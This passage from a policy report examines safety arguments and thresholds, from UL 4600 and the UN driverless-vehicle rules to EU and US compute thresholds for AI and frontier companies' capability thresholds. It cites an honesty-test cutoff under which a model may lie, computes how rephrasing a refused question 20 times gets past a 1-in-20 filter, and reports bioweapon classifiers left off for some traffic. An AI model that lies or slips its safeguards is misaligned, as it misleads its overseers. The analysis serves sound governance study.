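The best-known standard for these arguments is UL 4600, which the US standards organization Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020. Koopman led the drafting. The standard covers what a safety case must include, from sensors and machine learning to maintenance and the behavior of other road users. It has long lists of hazards, and developers must address each one or explain why they can ignore it. They must also choose "safety performance indicators", which are measurements with thresholds that show when a claim in the safety case may no longer hold. For example, a developer might track how often the car turns left into a gap shorter than seven seconds. The standard doesn't set a minimum number of test miles or a maximum crash rate, and it is voluntary unless a regulator or a contract requires it.

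In June 2026, the UN forum that sets international vehicle standards adopted two very similar regulations on automated driving under different treaties. Under UN Regulation No. 185, an authority approves a type of vehicle before sale, and other countries that apply the regulation recognize the approval. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Each government has to write it into national law and may add to it. China plans more detailed requirements, according to UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a summary from the UN commission that hosts the forum.

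Both regulations have four main parts:

- **Safety management:** The manufacturer must have an organization and procedures for finding and controlling risks over the system's whole life, and auditors check them.
- **Testing:** The manufacturer combines simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. It also has to show that its simulations are credible.
- **Safety case:** The manufacturer documents why the system can perform the entire driving task without unreasonable risk.
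- **Monitoring in service:** After the launch, the manufacturer tracks how the vehicles perform and reports to the authorities.

UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) records Japan's representative explaining that the drafts rely more on management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. This is sensible for a technology that changes quickly, because a fixed test track would soon have the same problem as the air bag test with its average-sized dummy. The drawback is that authorities in different countries may accept quite different arguments. The regulations' main common benchmark is a competent human driver. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that an automated system must drive at least as well as one.

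### Which human driver?

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a similar benchmark, requiring the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This is a higher benchmark than the average driver in Waymo's comparisons, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

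Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal US crashes. Without those crashes, the death rate over the same distance driven would have been about 0.64 per 100 million miles instead of 1.09, and the distance automated vehicles would have to drive without a death would rise from 275 million miles to about 466 million. This calculation overstates the effect of alcohol, since some of the crashes would have happened anyway, but it leaves out distraction and fatigue.

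Nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive, so nobody can properly calculate a crash rate for careful drivers. Waymo gives this as one reason for using all drivers as its baseline. To approximate a better driver, it compares its software with a model of an unimpaired person who is already watching the hazard.

Koopman wants a standard that also covers what happens before the hazard appears. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* applies his view to a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The street was full of children and double-parked cars. A model of reaction times shows how quickly a person would have braked once the child ran out. A careful driver would have slowed down earlier, because children near a school might run out at any moment.

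The British standard can therefore catch bad driving that hasn't yet hurt anyone. But it is vaguer than a crash rate, because two assessors can disagree about how slowly a careful driver would pass a school. Regulators could reduce the disagreement by setting speeds for particular situations, but developers would then have a reason to design vehicles to follow those speeds instead of adjusting to the conditions.

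### The Nimrod review: a safety case that assumed its conclusion

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that leaking fuel had most likely reached a very hot air pipe. The dangerous design was decades old. The aircraft had a recent safety case, written largely by its manufacturer, BAE Systems. Haddon-Cave considered it the best opportunity anyone had had to find the flaw.

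He concluded that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork documenting what they already believed. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without reading BAE's reports.

A left-turn case could fail in the same way. Engineers who are convinced their car is safe might simulate the turns it already handles well and set aside a difficult junction as unusual. The document would still have a claim, an argument and plenty of evidence, and an assessor who only checked that all three were present would approve it. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has criticized safety cases because people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She wants them to look for ways it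 is unsafe.

The comparison between safety cases and metrics is less one-sided than the Nimrod suggests, because a crash rate can also give false comfort, much as the aircraft's 30 years of flying did. But a wrong number is often easier to expose than a flawed safety case. If a bank reports too low a value-at-risk, its losses will exceed that figure too often within a year or so, while a weak argument can stay in a file until something goes wrong.

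### Independent assessors, stated doubts and operating data

Defenders of safety cases accept the criticism and propose three remedies. One is independent assessment, which UL 4600 requires. QinetiQ's role shows that formal independence is not enough, because an assessor must also read the evidence, understand it and be able to refuse approval. Regulators may find this hard. California's DMV asks for a description of the safety case and of how the evidence supports it, but not for all the evidence, which it considers technical and voluminous. It can request more information about incidents on public roads. This approach is practical for a department with limited staff, but the DMV may approve an argument without seeing a weakness in the data behind it.

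Another remedy is for the developer to write down what could make each claim false, as in the last column of the left-turn table, and then show how it has dealt with that possibility or admit that it hasn't. This makes it harder to leave a hazard unclassified without anyone noticing. Haddon-Cave suggested the name "risk case" to encourage the same habit. But a list of doubts includes only what its authors thought of, and the risk assessments for Fukushima left out tsunamis.

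Operating data can reveal flaws in a safety case. Suppose the developer predicts no more than one collision per million left turns, but its cars have six collisions in their first 2 million. If the prediction were right, the chance of six or more would be under 2%. The developer would have to find out which part of the argument is wrong, and the regulator could restrict left turns in the meantime. This is essentially a backtest, and it works only because the safety case contains a numerical prediction that can be checked against operating data. Waymo uses crash data in this way. It says its safety case determines whether a software version is safe enough to release, and crash comparisons help to check the process afterwards.

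The reports' weakness is that companies write them. Jang used a language model to classify crashes from the companies' descriptions and compared the results with separate data on which part of each vehicle was hit. The automated vehicle had struck the other one in 26 crashes according to those data, but the model classified only 7 of them that way. Model error may explain part of the difference. But in 237 of the 512 crashes for which companies had named a police agency elsewhere in the form, the description left out the police and made the crash look too minor to report.

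In October 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which stopped and then dragged her about 20 feet. California took away Cruise's driverless permits after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging began. General Motors, Cruise's owner, later closed the robotaxi service.

Since 2025, federal rules have required fewer reports of trivial contacts, which makes the data easier to use. Teoh and colleagues recommend that companies also report their mileage by month and location, and record injuries and crash types the way police do. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president warns that the current system can't support continuous monitoring as fleets expand. Without mileage from every company, a regulator can check the predictions in Waymo's safety case against its crash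 rate, but has to take the arguments of Waymo's competitors largely on trust.

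## Training compute as the legal trigger for AI duties

For AI, lawmakers chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, as the trigger for extra duties. Developers know this number before they release a model, whereas a regulator can learn a robotaxi's crash rate only after the cars have driven millions of miles. The extra duties begin above 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and above 10^26 FLOP in California.

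### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act has basic rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and stricter rules for those with "systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, the stricter rules apply to a model with "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

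The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

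Under Article 52, a developer can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission, by arguing that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission can put a model below 10^25 FLOP in the stricter group if it finds that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. The law therefore allows for the threshold being wrong in either direction, but someone has to make the case for each exception.

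The threshold only selects models for scrutiny. A model trained with 1.01×10^25 FLOP is hardly more dangerous than one trained with 0.99×10^25, and the Act sets no higher tier for a model at 10^27. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold still has to do all its safety work, including tests for dangerous abilities.

### The 10^26 definitions in California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. Every developer of such a model must publish a report when it releases one and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The revenue test exempts small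 companies from the heaviest duties, which the EU's threshold does only indirectly.

The RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in June 2025 covered models above the same 10^26 threshold if the compute cost more than $100 million. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model, meaning smaller models trained to imitate it, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. When the governor signed the act in December 2025, she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

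### Estimating the compute of one model

A common rule gives a good first estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. For each token, the model makes its prediction using about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

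Meta released Llama 3.1 70B in July 2024. It has about 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (7×10^10) × (1.5×10^13) = 6.3×10^24 FLOP

This is 63% of the EU threshold. The largest model in the same family has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP, almost four times the EU threshold but well below the American one.

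An estimate from the hardware can give a different answer. Meta reported about 7 million hours of chip time for the 70-billion-parameter model, on chips that can perform at most 9.89×10^14 operations per second. Chips never reach their maximum in practice. If these ran at 40% of it, close to what Meta reported for the larger model, the total is:

(7×10^6 hours) × 3,600 × (9.89×10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 1.0×10^25 FLOP

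This method puts the model almost exactly at the threshold. The two estimates agree only if the chips ran at about 25% of their maximum. The gap could come from slower chips or from work the first formula leaves out, such as later stages of training.

The formula should also count only the parameters used for each token, which in "mixture of experts" models are a fraction of the total. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Counting all the parameters would wrongly give about 6×10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold.

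### How counting rules change the answer

Developers now do much more than train a model once on existing text. The next table starts with the 6.3×10^24 FLOP from the formula and adds invented amounts for other kinds of work. Producing text takes about 2 × parameters × tokens FLOP, because the model makes predictions without adjusting its parameters.

| What the count includes | Extra FLOP | Total | Against 10^25 |
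|---|---|---|---|
| Basic training only | – | 6.3×10^24 | Below |
| Synthetic data: the 405-billion-parameter model writes 5 trillion of the training tokens | 4.1×10^24 | 1.04×10^25 | Above |
| Distillation: the larger model makes a prediction for all 15 trillion tokens, and the smaller one learns to imitate it | 1.2×10^25 | 1.8×10^25 | Above |
| The same distillation, plus the larger model's own training | 5.0×10^25 | 5.6×10^25 | Above |
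| Reinforcement learning: the model writes 20 trillion tokens of attempts at problems and learns from the best 5 trillion | 4.9×10^24 | 1.12×10^25 | Above |
| The same reinforcement learning, without the discarded attempts | 2.8×10^24 | 9.1×10^24 | Below |

The Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, settle some of these cases. They define the total to include activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The compute used to generate the synthetic data in the second row should therefore count.

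The larger model's own training is harder to classify. Without it there would be nothing to imitate, but if a developer distills ten small models from one large one, counting the large model's training in full each time would give every small model a compute total at least as high as the large model's. A developer that buys another company's outputs may not know how much compute went into them.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, covers these questions most fully. It recommends counting all computation that directly contributes to updating the released model's parameters, with specific exclusions. The last two rows are still open to argument under this rule. The discarded attempts did not update any parameters, but the developer had to produce them to find the good ones.

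A different rule applies when one company modifies another's model. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested that the modifying company should normally become the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 6×10^25 FLOP, a company could add 1.9×10^25 without taking on a provider's duties, even though training a new model with that much compute would put it well over the threshold. The rule spares the many businesses that make small adjustments, but it also allows the most extra compute to those that modify the most powerful models.

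### The case for compute

Erben and colleagues argue for compute mainly on grounds of timing, verification and cost. A developer has to reserve chips and money in advance, so it should know one to three weeks before the main training begins that a model will cross the threshold. Test results, by contrast, aren't available until there is a model to test.

Outsiders can also check the number without seeing the model's design. A regulator can compare the parameter estimate with the hardware estimate, or ask a cloud company how much compute a customer used. But the Llama example suggests that honest estimates can differ by 60%, so a comparison would reveal only large misstatements. Erben and colleagues also doubt that regulators could verify compute comprehensively without new legal powers or international agreements.

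A compute threshold is meant to keep the burden on companies that can afford it, since training with more compute costs more. This worked better when chips were slower and more expensive. At $2 an hour per chip and 40% of maximum speed, 10^25 FLOP now costs about $14 million, which many companies far from the frontier can afford.

Compute thresholds rely on a link between training compute and ability. Erben and colleagues reproduce data on 231 language models in which larger training runs generally led to lower loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They conclude that compute is an imperfect proxy, but that every other measure available before release is worse.

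### Where compute and ability come apart

In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025), Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche question whether high training compute is sufficient, or even necessary, for a model to be risky. They expect distillation, fine-tuning and small specialized models to make compute a worse proxy for risk, and want the Commission to reconsider its use. Amazon and Microsoft, which both have an interest in lighter rules, supported the project, but the technical objections are sound.

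Better methods let developers get more from the same compute, so increasingly capable models can stay below a fixed threshold. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the gains multiply, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 could match one trained with about 4.4×10^26 FLOP in 2019. They measured these gains at 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU threshold, so the figure for large models could be quite different.

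Models can also improve after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss after pretraining but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The EU's compute count includes reinforcement learning in principle, but a modest amount of it can improve a model far more than the same compute would in pretraining.

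Compute used after release does not count toward the threshold. A reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens before answering uses about 100 times as much compute per question as one that writes 100, and may solve much harder problems, but the extra tokens do not add to its training compute. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models.

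### Avoidance that has happened and avoidance that might

There seems to be no documented case of a developer keeping a model below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP to avoid these laws. Erben and colleagues warn that every definition of compute rewards designs that technically comply but defeat its purpose, though they are reasoning from incentives rather than from observed cases.

A related rule about chips provides the best documented example of how quickly a company can design a product around a technical threshold when enough money depends on it. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of chips that combined high computing speed with a data transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Within weeks, Nvidia was legally offering China the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the same computing speed but a transfer rate cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. A year later,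 the US government dropped the transfer rate from its test and restricted the A800 too.

An AI developer close to the threshold could do something similar with little loss of performance. By a common approximation, loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05. A developer that planned to use 1.1×10^25 FLOP could cut this to 10^25, the most it can use without triggering the presumption, and its loss would rise by only about 0.5%. But a developer planning to use 10^27 FLOP would have to give up 99% of its compute. Mid-sized developers therefore have the strongest incentive to stay under the threshold, and their avoidance would matter less for the most dangerous models.

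It would also be hard to prove that a company kept a model below the threshold to avoid the duties. Companies have good commercial reasons to train smaller models, which are cheaper to run. An unusual number of models just below 10^25 FLOP would be suspicious, but many developers no longer publish their compute, and outside estimates are probably too rough to show such a cluster.

### Three years at 10^25

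When EU negotiators agreed on the threshold in December 2023, probably only GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra were above it. By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the compute of published models, had identified more than 30 models above it.

Reports conflict on how many models Epoch counted above the EU AI Act's systemic risk threshold in 2026. Tech Jack Solutions' *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* put the number at 12 in April, while *Models Above EU AI Act Systemic Risk Threshold Have More Than Doubled* (2026), on the same website, put it above 30 in May. The lower figure may cover only "notable" models, since it is well below Epoch's count from the year before. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026), Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months.

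Several groups have asked for a higher threshold. France and Germany wanted to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading researcher who often warns about AI's dangers, also supported a revision. Erben and colleagues recommended 10^26 FLOP because the current threshold covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

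They were also concerned about the regulator's capacity. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), or about one person for each of the 30 models it has to examine. Erben and colleagues would use the threshold to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which would leave two or three people for each.

Whether the threshold should go up or down depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to find the most advanced models has to rise with the largest training runs. Erben and colleagues report that the compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to rise to roughly 10^27 over three years to keep pace. But if regulators want to find every model with a certain dangerous ability, the threshold has to fall as training becomes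 more efficient. If the compute needed halves each year, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would take about 1.25×10^24 in 2026. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the most advanced models, which favors raising the threshold, although a dangerous model can remain dangerous after more advanced ones appear.

The Commission can change the compute threshold without a new law. Article 51 requires it to do so "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within a few months. This procedure is much faster than the US nuclear regulator's, which took seven years to produce its new reactor rule.

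In July 2025, the Commission intended to brief member states that September on an update to the threshold. In February 2026, its priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). It had not committed to a change by April, and it does not seem to have adopted one by early December. Three years is short compared with the delay in replacing value-at-risk, and keeping the number fixed gives developers some certainty. But this already looks like a mild case of ossification, because experts and governments had called for an update before enforcement began.

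### What faster progress means for a fixed number

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published loss figures for 13 of the company's models, measured on the company's own code before reinforcement learning. The evaluation group METR analyzed the figures, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast.

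The implications for a compute threshold depend on what reduced the loss. If the loss started at 1 and followed the approximation used above, a 1.6-fold increase in compute alone could reduce it by 0.022, but a reduction of 0.156 would take about a 30-fold increase. That is far more than one year of normal growth, which suggests that OpenAI also found more efficient methods. In a comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a METR employee, speaking personally, said he preferred loss to compute as a measure because efficiency gains seem to be a large part of the acceleration.

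The forum post *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a less dramatic explanation. It argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its basic training for two years and then caught up, while also applying two years of ordinary research. At four- to fivefold growth a year, two missed years would be a factor of 16 to 25, so the catch-up could explain most of the acceleration in this example. The 30-fold figure depends heavily on the assumed starting loss, and the published losses alone cannot separate extra compute from better methods.

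OpenAI's own duties are the same under either explanation, because its leading models probably already used far more than 10^25 FLOP in training, but the difference matters for companies trying to catch up. If the gains came from extra compute, a competitor would need similar compute to match them, so its model would still exceed the threshold. If they came from better methods, competitors could copy those methods, and some could reach the same abilities while staying below the threshold.

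*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the post that released the data, proposes loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Loss would reflect improvements from more efficient methods, which compute misses, but it can miss other large gains in capability. OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, whereas the EU's compute count includes it.

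Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates the size of this gap from 19 reasoning models that anyone can download. At the same loss, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best such models regardless of loss. If the result also holds for the leading companies, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Developers could also game the limit. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite loss on ordinary text but can still be as capable as any other.

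## Capability thresholds in frontier AI safety frameworks

Training compute doesn't directly show what a model can do, so the leading AI companies also set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they call for stronger safeguards. They publish these thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, their policies for managing severe risks from their most capable models. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund on the blog of GovAI, an AI governance research institute.

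Frameworks and laws use three kinds of threshold:

- A risk threshold limits the probability of a given harm, as the US nuclear health objectives do. An AI version might allow a model at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of helping someone to start an epidemic.
- A capability threshold describes what a model can do, such as helping a science graduate to make a known biological weapon.
- An outcome threshold defines how much harm counts as a catastrophe. In California's SB 53, it is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

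Capability is a proxy for risk. Two equally capable models can pose very different risks if one has working safeguards and anyone can download and modify the other.

### One threshold, from threat to safeguard

Anthropic's threshold for known biological weapons has the longest public record. The company's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes the threat as someone with a basic scientific education who wants to make such a weapon but lacks the expertise. The internet offers contradictory instructions and no help when a step goes wrong, whereas a capable model could act as an assistant. Anthropic gave biology priority because an outbreak can spread far beyond its first target, and cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have made materials easier to get.

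Under Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses the threshold if it can "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic has used three kinds of evidence to judge whether a model can do this.

The cheapest way to check whether a model has reached a capability threshold is a written test. The biosecurity group SecureBio designed one on troubleshooting virology experiments. Within a year, Claude's score rose from below that of leading experts to well above it, even though the experts answered questions only in their own specialities.

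Controlled trials test something closer to the actual threat. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, while the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefense experts graded the plans. Participants who used Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical mistakes. A similar experiment in 2023, with older models, found no significant difference.

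The third kind of evidence comes from real laboratories. In a 2024 pilot with eight participants and basic protocols, Anthropic saw no sign that Claude helped. But the participants without it did surprisingly well, which suggests that hands-on skill may be less of a barrier than many people assume. Eight people are far too few to settle either point. Suppose four of them had Claude and it raised their chance of completing a task from 25% to 75%. A standard significance test would detect this effect only if everyone with Claude succeeded and everyone without it failed, which would happen about 10% of the time.

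None of these tests had a set score that counted as crossing the threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it decided that it could no longer confidently rule out the danger, so it switched on its "ASL-3" protections as a precaution. These include stronger security against theft of the model and classifiers, programs that scan questions and answers and block dangerous biological content.

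A safeguard can also fail after everyone agrees it is necessary. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on contractors' traffic until April 2026, eleven months after their introduction. A better capability test would not have prevented this lapse, which Anthropic itself disclosed in a risk report that August.

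### Which companies use numbers

The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy with three frameworks from 2025: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April), xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September).

| Developer | Threshold or test for biological weapons | Numerical cutoffs | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical training | For automated AI research: twice the normal rate of progress, or models that replace all its researchers at no more than about five times the cost | The company's own plans, alongside stricter recommendations for the whole industry |
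| OpenAI | Meaningful help for novices who want to create known threats | For "Critical" self-improvement: a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Safeguards before release at the "High" level, and during development at "Critical" |
| Google DeepMind | Help for attackers with low or medium resources that adds severe expected harm | None in the main thresholds | Stronger security, and a safety case before release |
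| xAI | How often the model answers restricted questions | Fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions answered, and lies in fewer than half the cases of an honesty test | Conditions for release |

The first three companies describe their biological thresholds in words and use numbers, if at all, for the speed of AI research. xAI has the firmest cutoffs, but they measure how a model behaves with its safeguards on rather than what it can do. They are also fairly loose. With a model at the 1-in-20 cutoff, someone who rephrased a forbidden question 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting an answer if the attempts were independent.

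None of the four companies sets a maximum probability of catastrophe, so none has a risk threshold like the ones nuclear regulators use.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic had to rule out danger before releasing a model without extra safeguards. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025, allowed release only if the model was far enough below the capability thresholds or already had the safeguards those thresholds required.

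This worked while models failed the tests. By early 2026, Claude passed most of the biology tests that Anthropic could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic (2026) calls this the "zone of ambiguity" in its announcement of version 3.0.

Suppose every dangerous model would pass a quick biology test, along with half of the harmless ones, and experts give a new model a 20% chance of being dangerous. If the model fails, they can rule out the danger, but if it passes, the chance rises only to 33%. Once almost every new model passes, dangerous or not, a pass hardly changes the estimate.

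Longer studies were supposed to resolve the ambiguity, and Anthropic supported a larger laboratory trial. The results were still ambiguous, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. This delay weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. Suppose a study takes nine months and a developer releases a new model every three months. If the study finds that the tested model gave novices real help, its successors probably do too, but a finding that it didn't is poor evidence about a model three generations newer.

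Other thresholds had the same problem. The threshold for automated research was then the ability to fully replace an entry-level AI researcher. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) concluded on its policy's update page that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this, but added that the ability was becoming harder to rule out and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like".

Version 3.0, published on February 24, made several changes:

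- Anthropic dropped the language that implied it would pause development or release if it could not keep risks acceptable.
- It separated what it will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model moved into the second group.
- It stopped specifying safeguards two capability levels ahead.
- It began to publish a risk report every three to six months and a "roadmap" of safety goals, which are public but not binding.

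Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including the ASL-3 protections. Its main reason for rewriting its safety framework was competition. It argued that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also cited slow government action and the difficulty of meeting the highest security standards alone.

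Williams and Freund report a further reason, closer to the incentives that banks face. Crossing a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed it. Companies rarely acknowledge that their own safety rules gave them a motive to understate risk.

### GovAI researchers' approval and their worry

Williams and Freund, writing for themselves rather than for GovAI, disliked Anthropic's policy update at first but came to support it on balance. They argue that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a commitment it won't follow. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the old policy let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. They value the risk reports because these cover models that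 Anthropic uses internally and explain why it decided to go ahead.

They still have serious concerns. Without the pause commitment, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because reporting a high risk will attract less attention than breaking a promise. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and some may use the update as an excuse to weaken their commitments without becoming more transparent. Anthropic also still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

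The argument from honesty is good, but the old rule was easier to check. Anyone can see whether a company has released a model, whereas judging whether a risk report is persuasive takes expertise and often confidential data. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on non-public material, concluded that Anthropic's first report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk from automated research. A reader of the public version could hardly have established that alone.

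### A numerical threshold that experts read differently

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is its most numerical, and it was the first real test of the new policy. A company can meet it in two ways. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without that help.
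2. Automated research could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more chips.
3. If the trend continues, even faster acceleration seems likely.

Anthropic explains a doubling in the rate of progress with an example. Suppose that in a normal year compute triples and methods improve threefold, which together equal a ninefold increase in compute. Two such years equal an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), so the rate has doubled when one year brings an 81-fold gain.

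In August 2026, Anthropic reported that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR checked the confidential version and calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. In the example above, a factor of 1.97 gives a gain of about 76-fold (9^1.97) and a factor of two gives 81-fold, but nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell these apart.

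METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned towards thinking the models had not. However, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the review, concluded from its public findings that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold.

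On November 10, Anthropic declared in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected acceleration as well as observed acceleration. This is reasonable, because a speed-up appears in test results only after the research behind it is finished. But forecasts are harder to check than results. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Zinner notes that the removed evidence included forecasts for future models.

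Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to measures such as recording all its critical AI development and searching the records for threats. It must also get an outside review of any risk report with significant redactions. It must delay development only in certain cases, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It can still choose to pause at other times. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

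### How a developer can influence its own result

A developer that tests its own model chooses the tests, how much effort to put into eliciting the model's capabilities, and where to set the threshold, much as banks choose the risk models that determine their capital requirements. The level of effort is the least visible of these choices.

Suppose a model solves each dangerous task in a test on 10% of attempts. An evaluator who allows one attempt per task will report a success rate of about 10%. An evaluator who allows ten attempts, and counts a task as solved if any of them succeeds, will report about 65% (1 − 0.9^10) if the attempts are independent. A determined attacker would keep trying, so the one-attempt figure understates the danger even though nobody has falsified anything.

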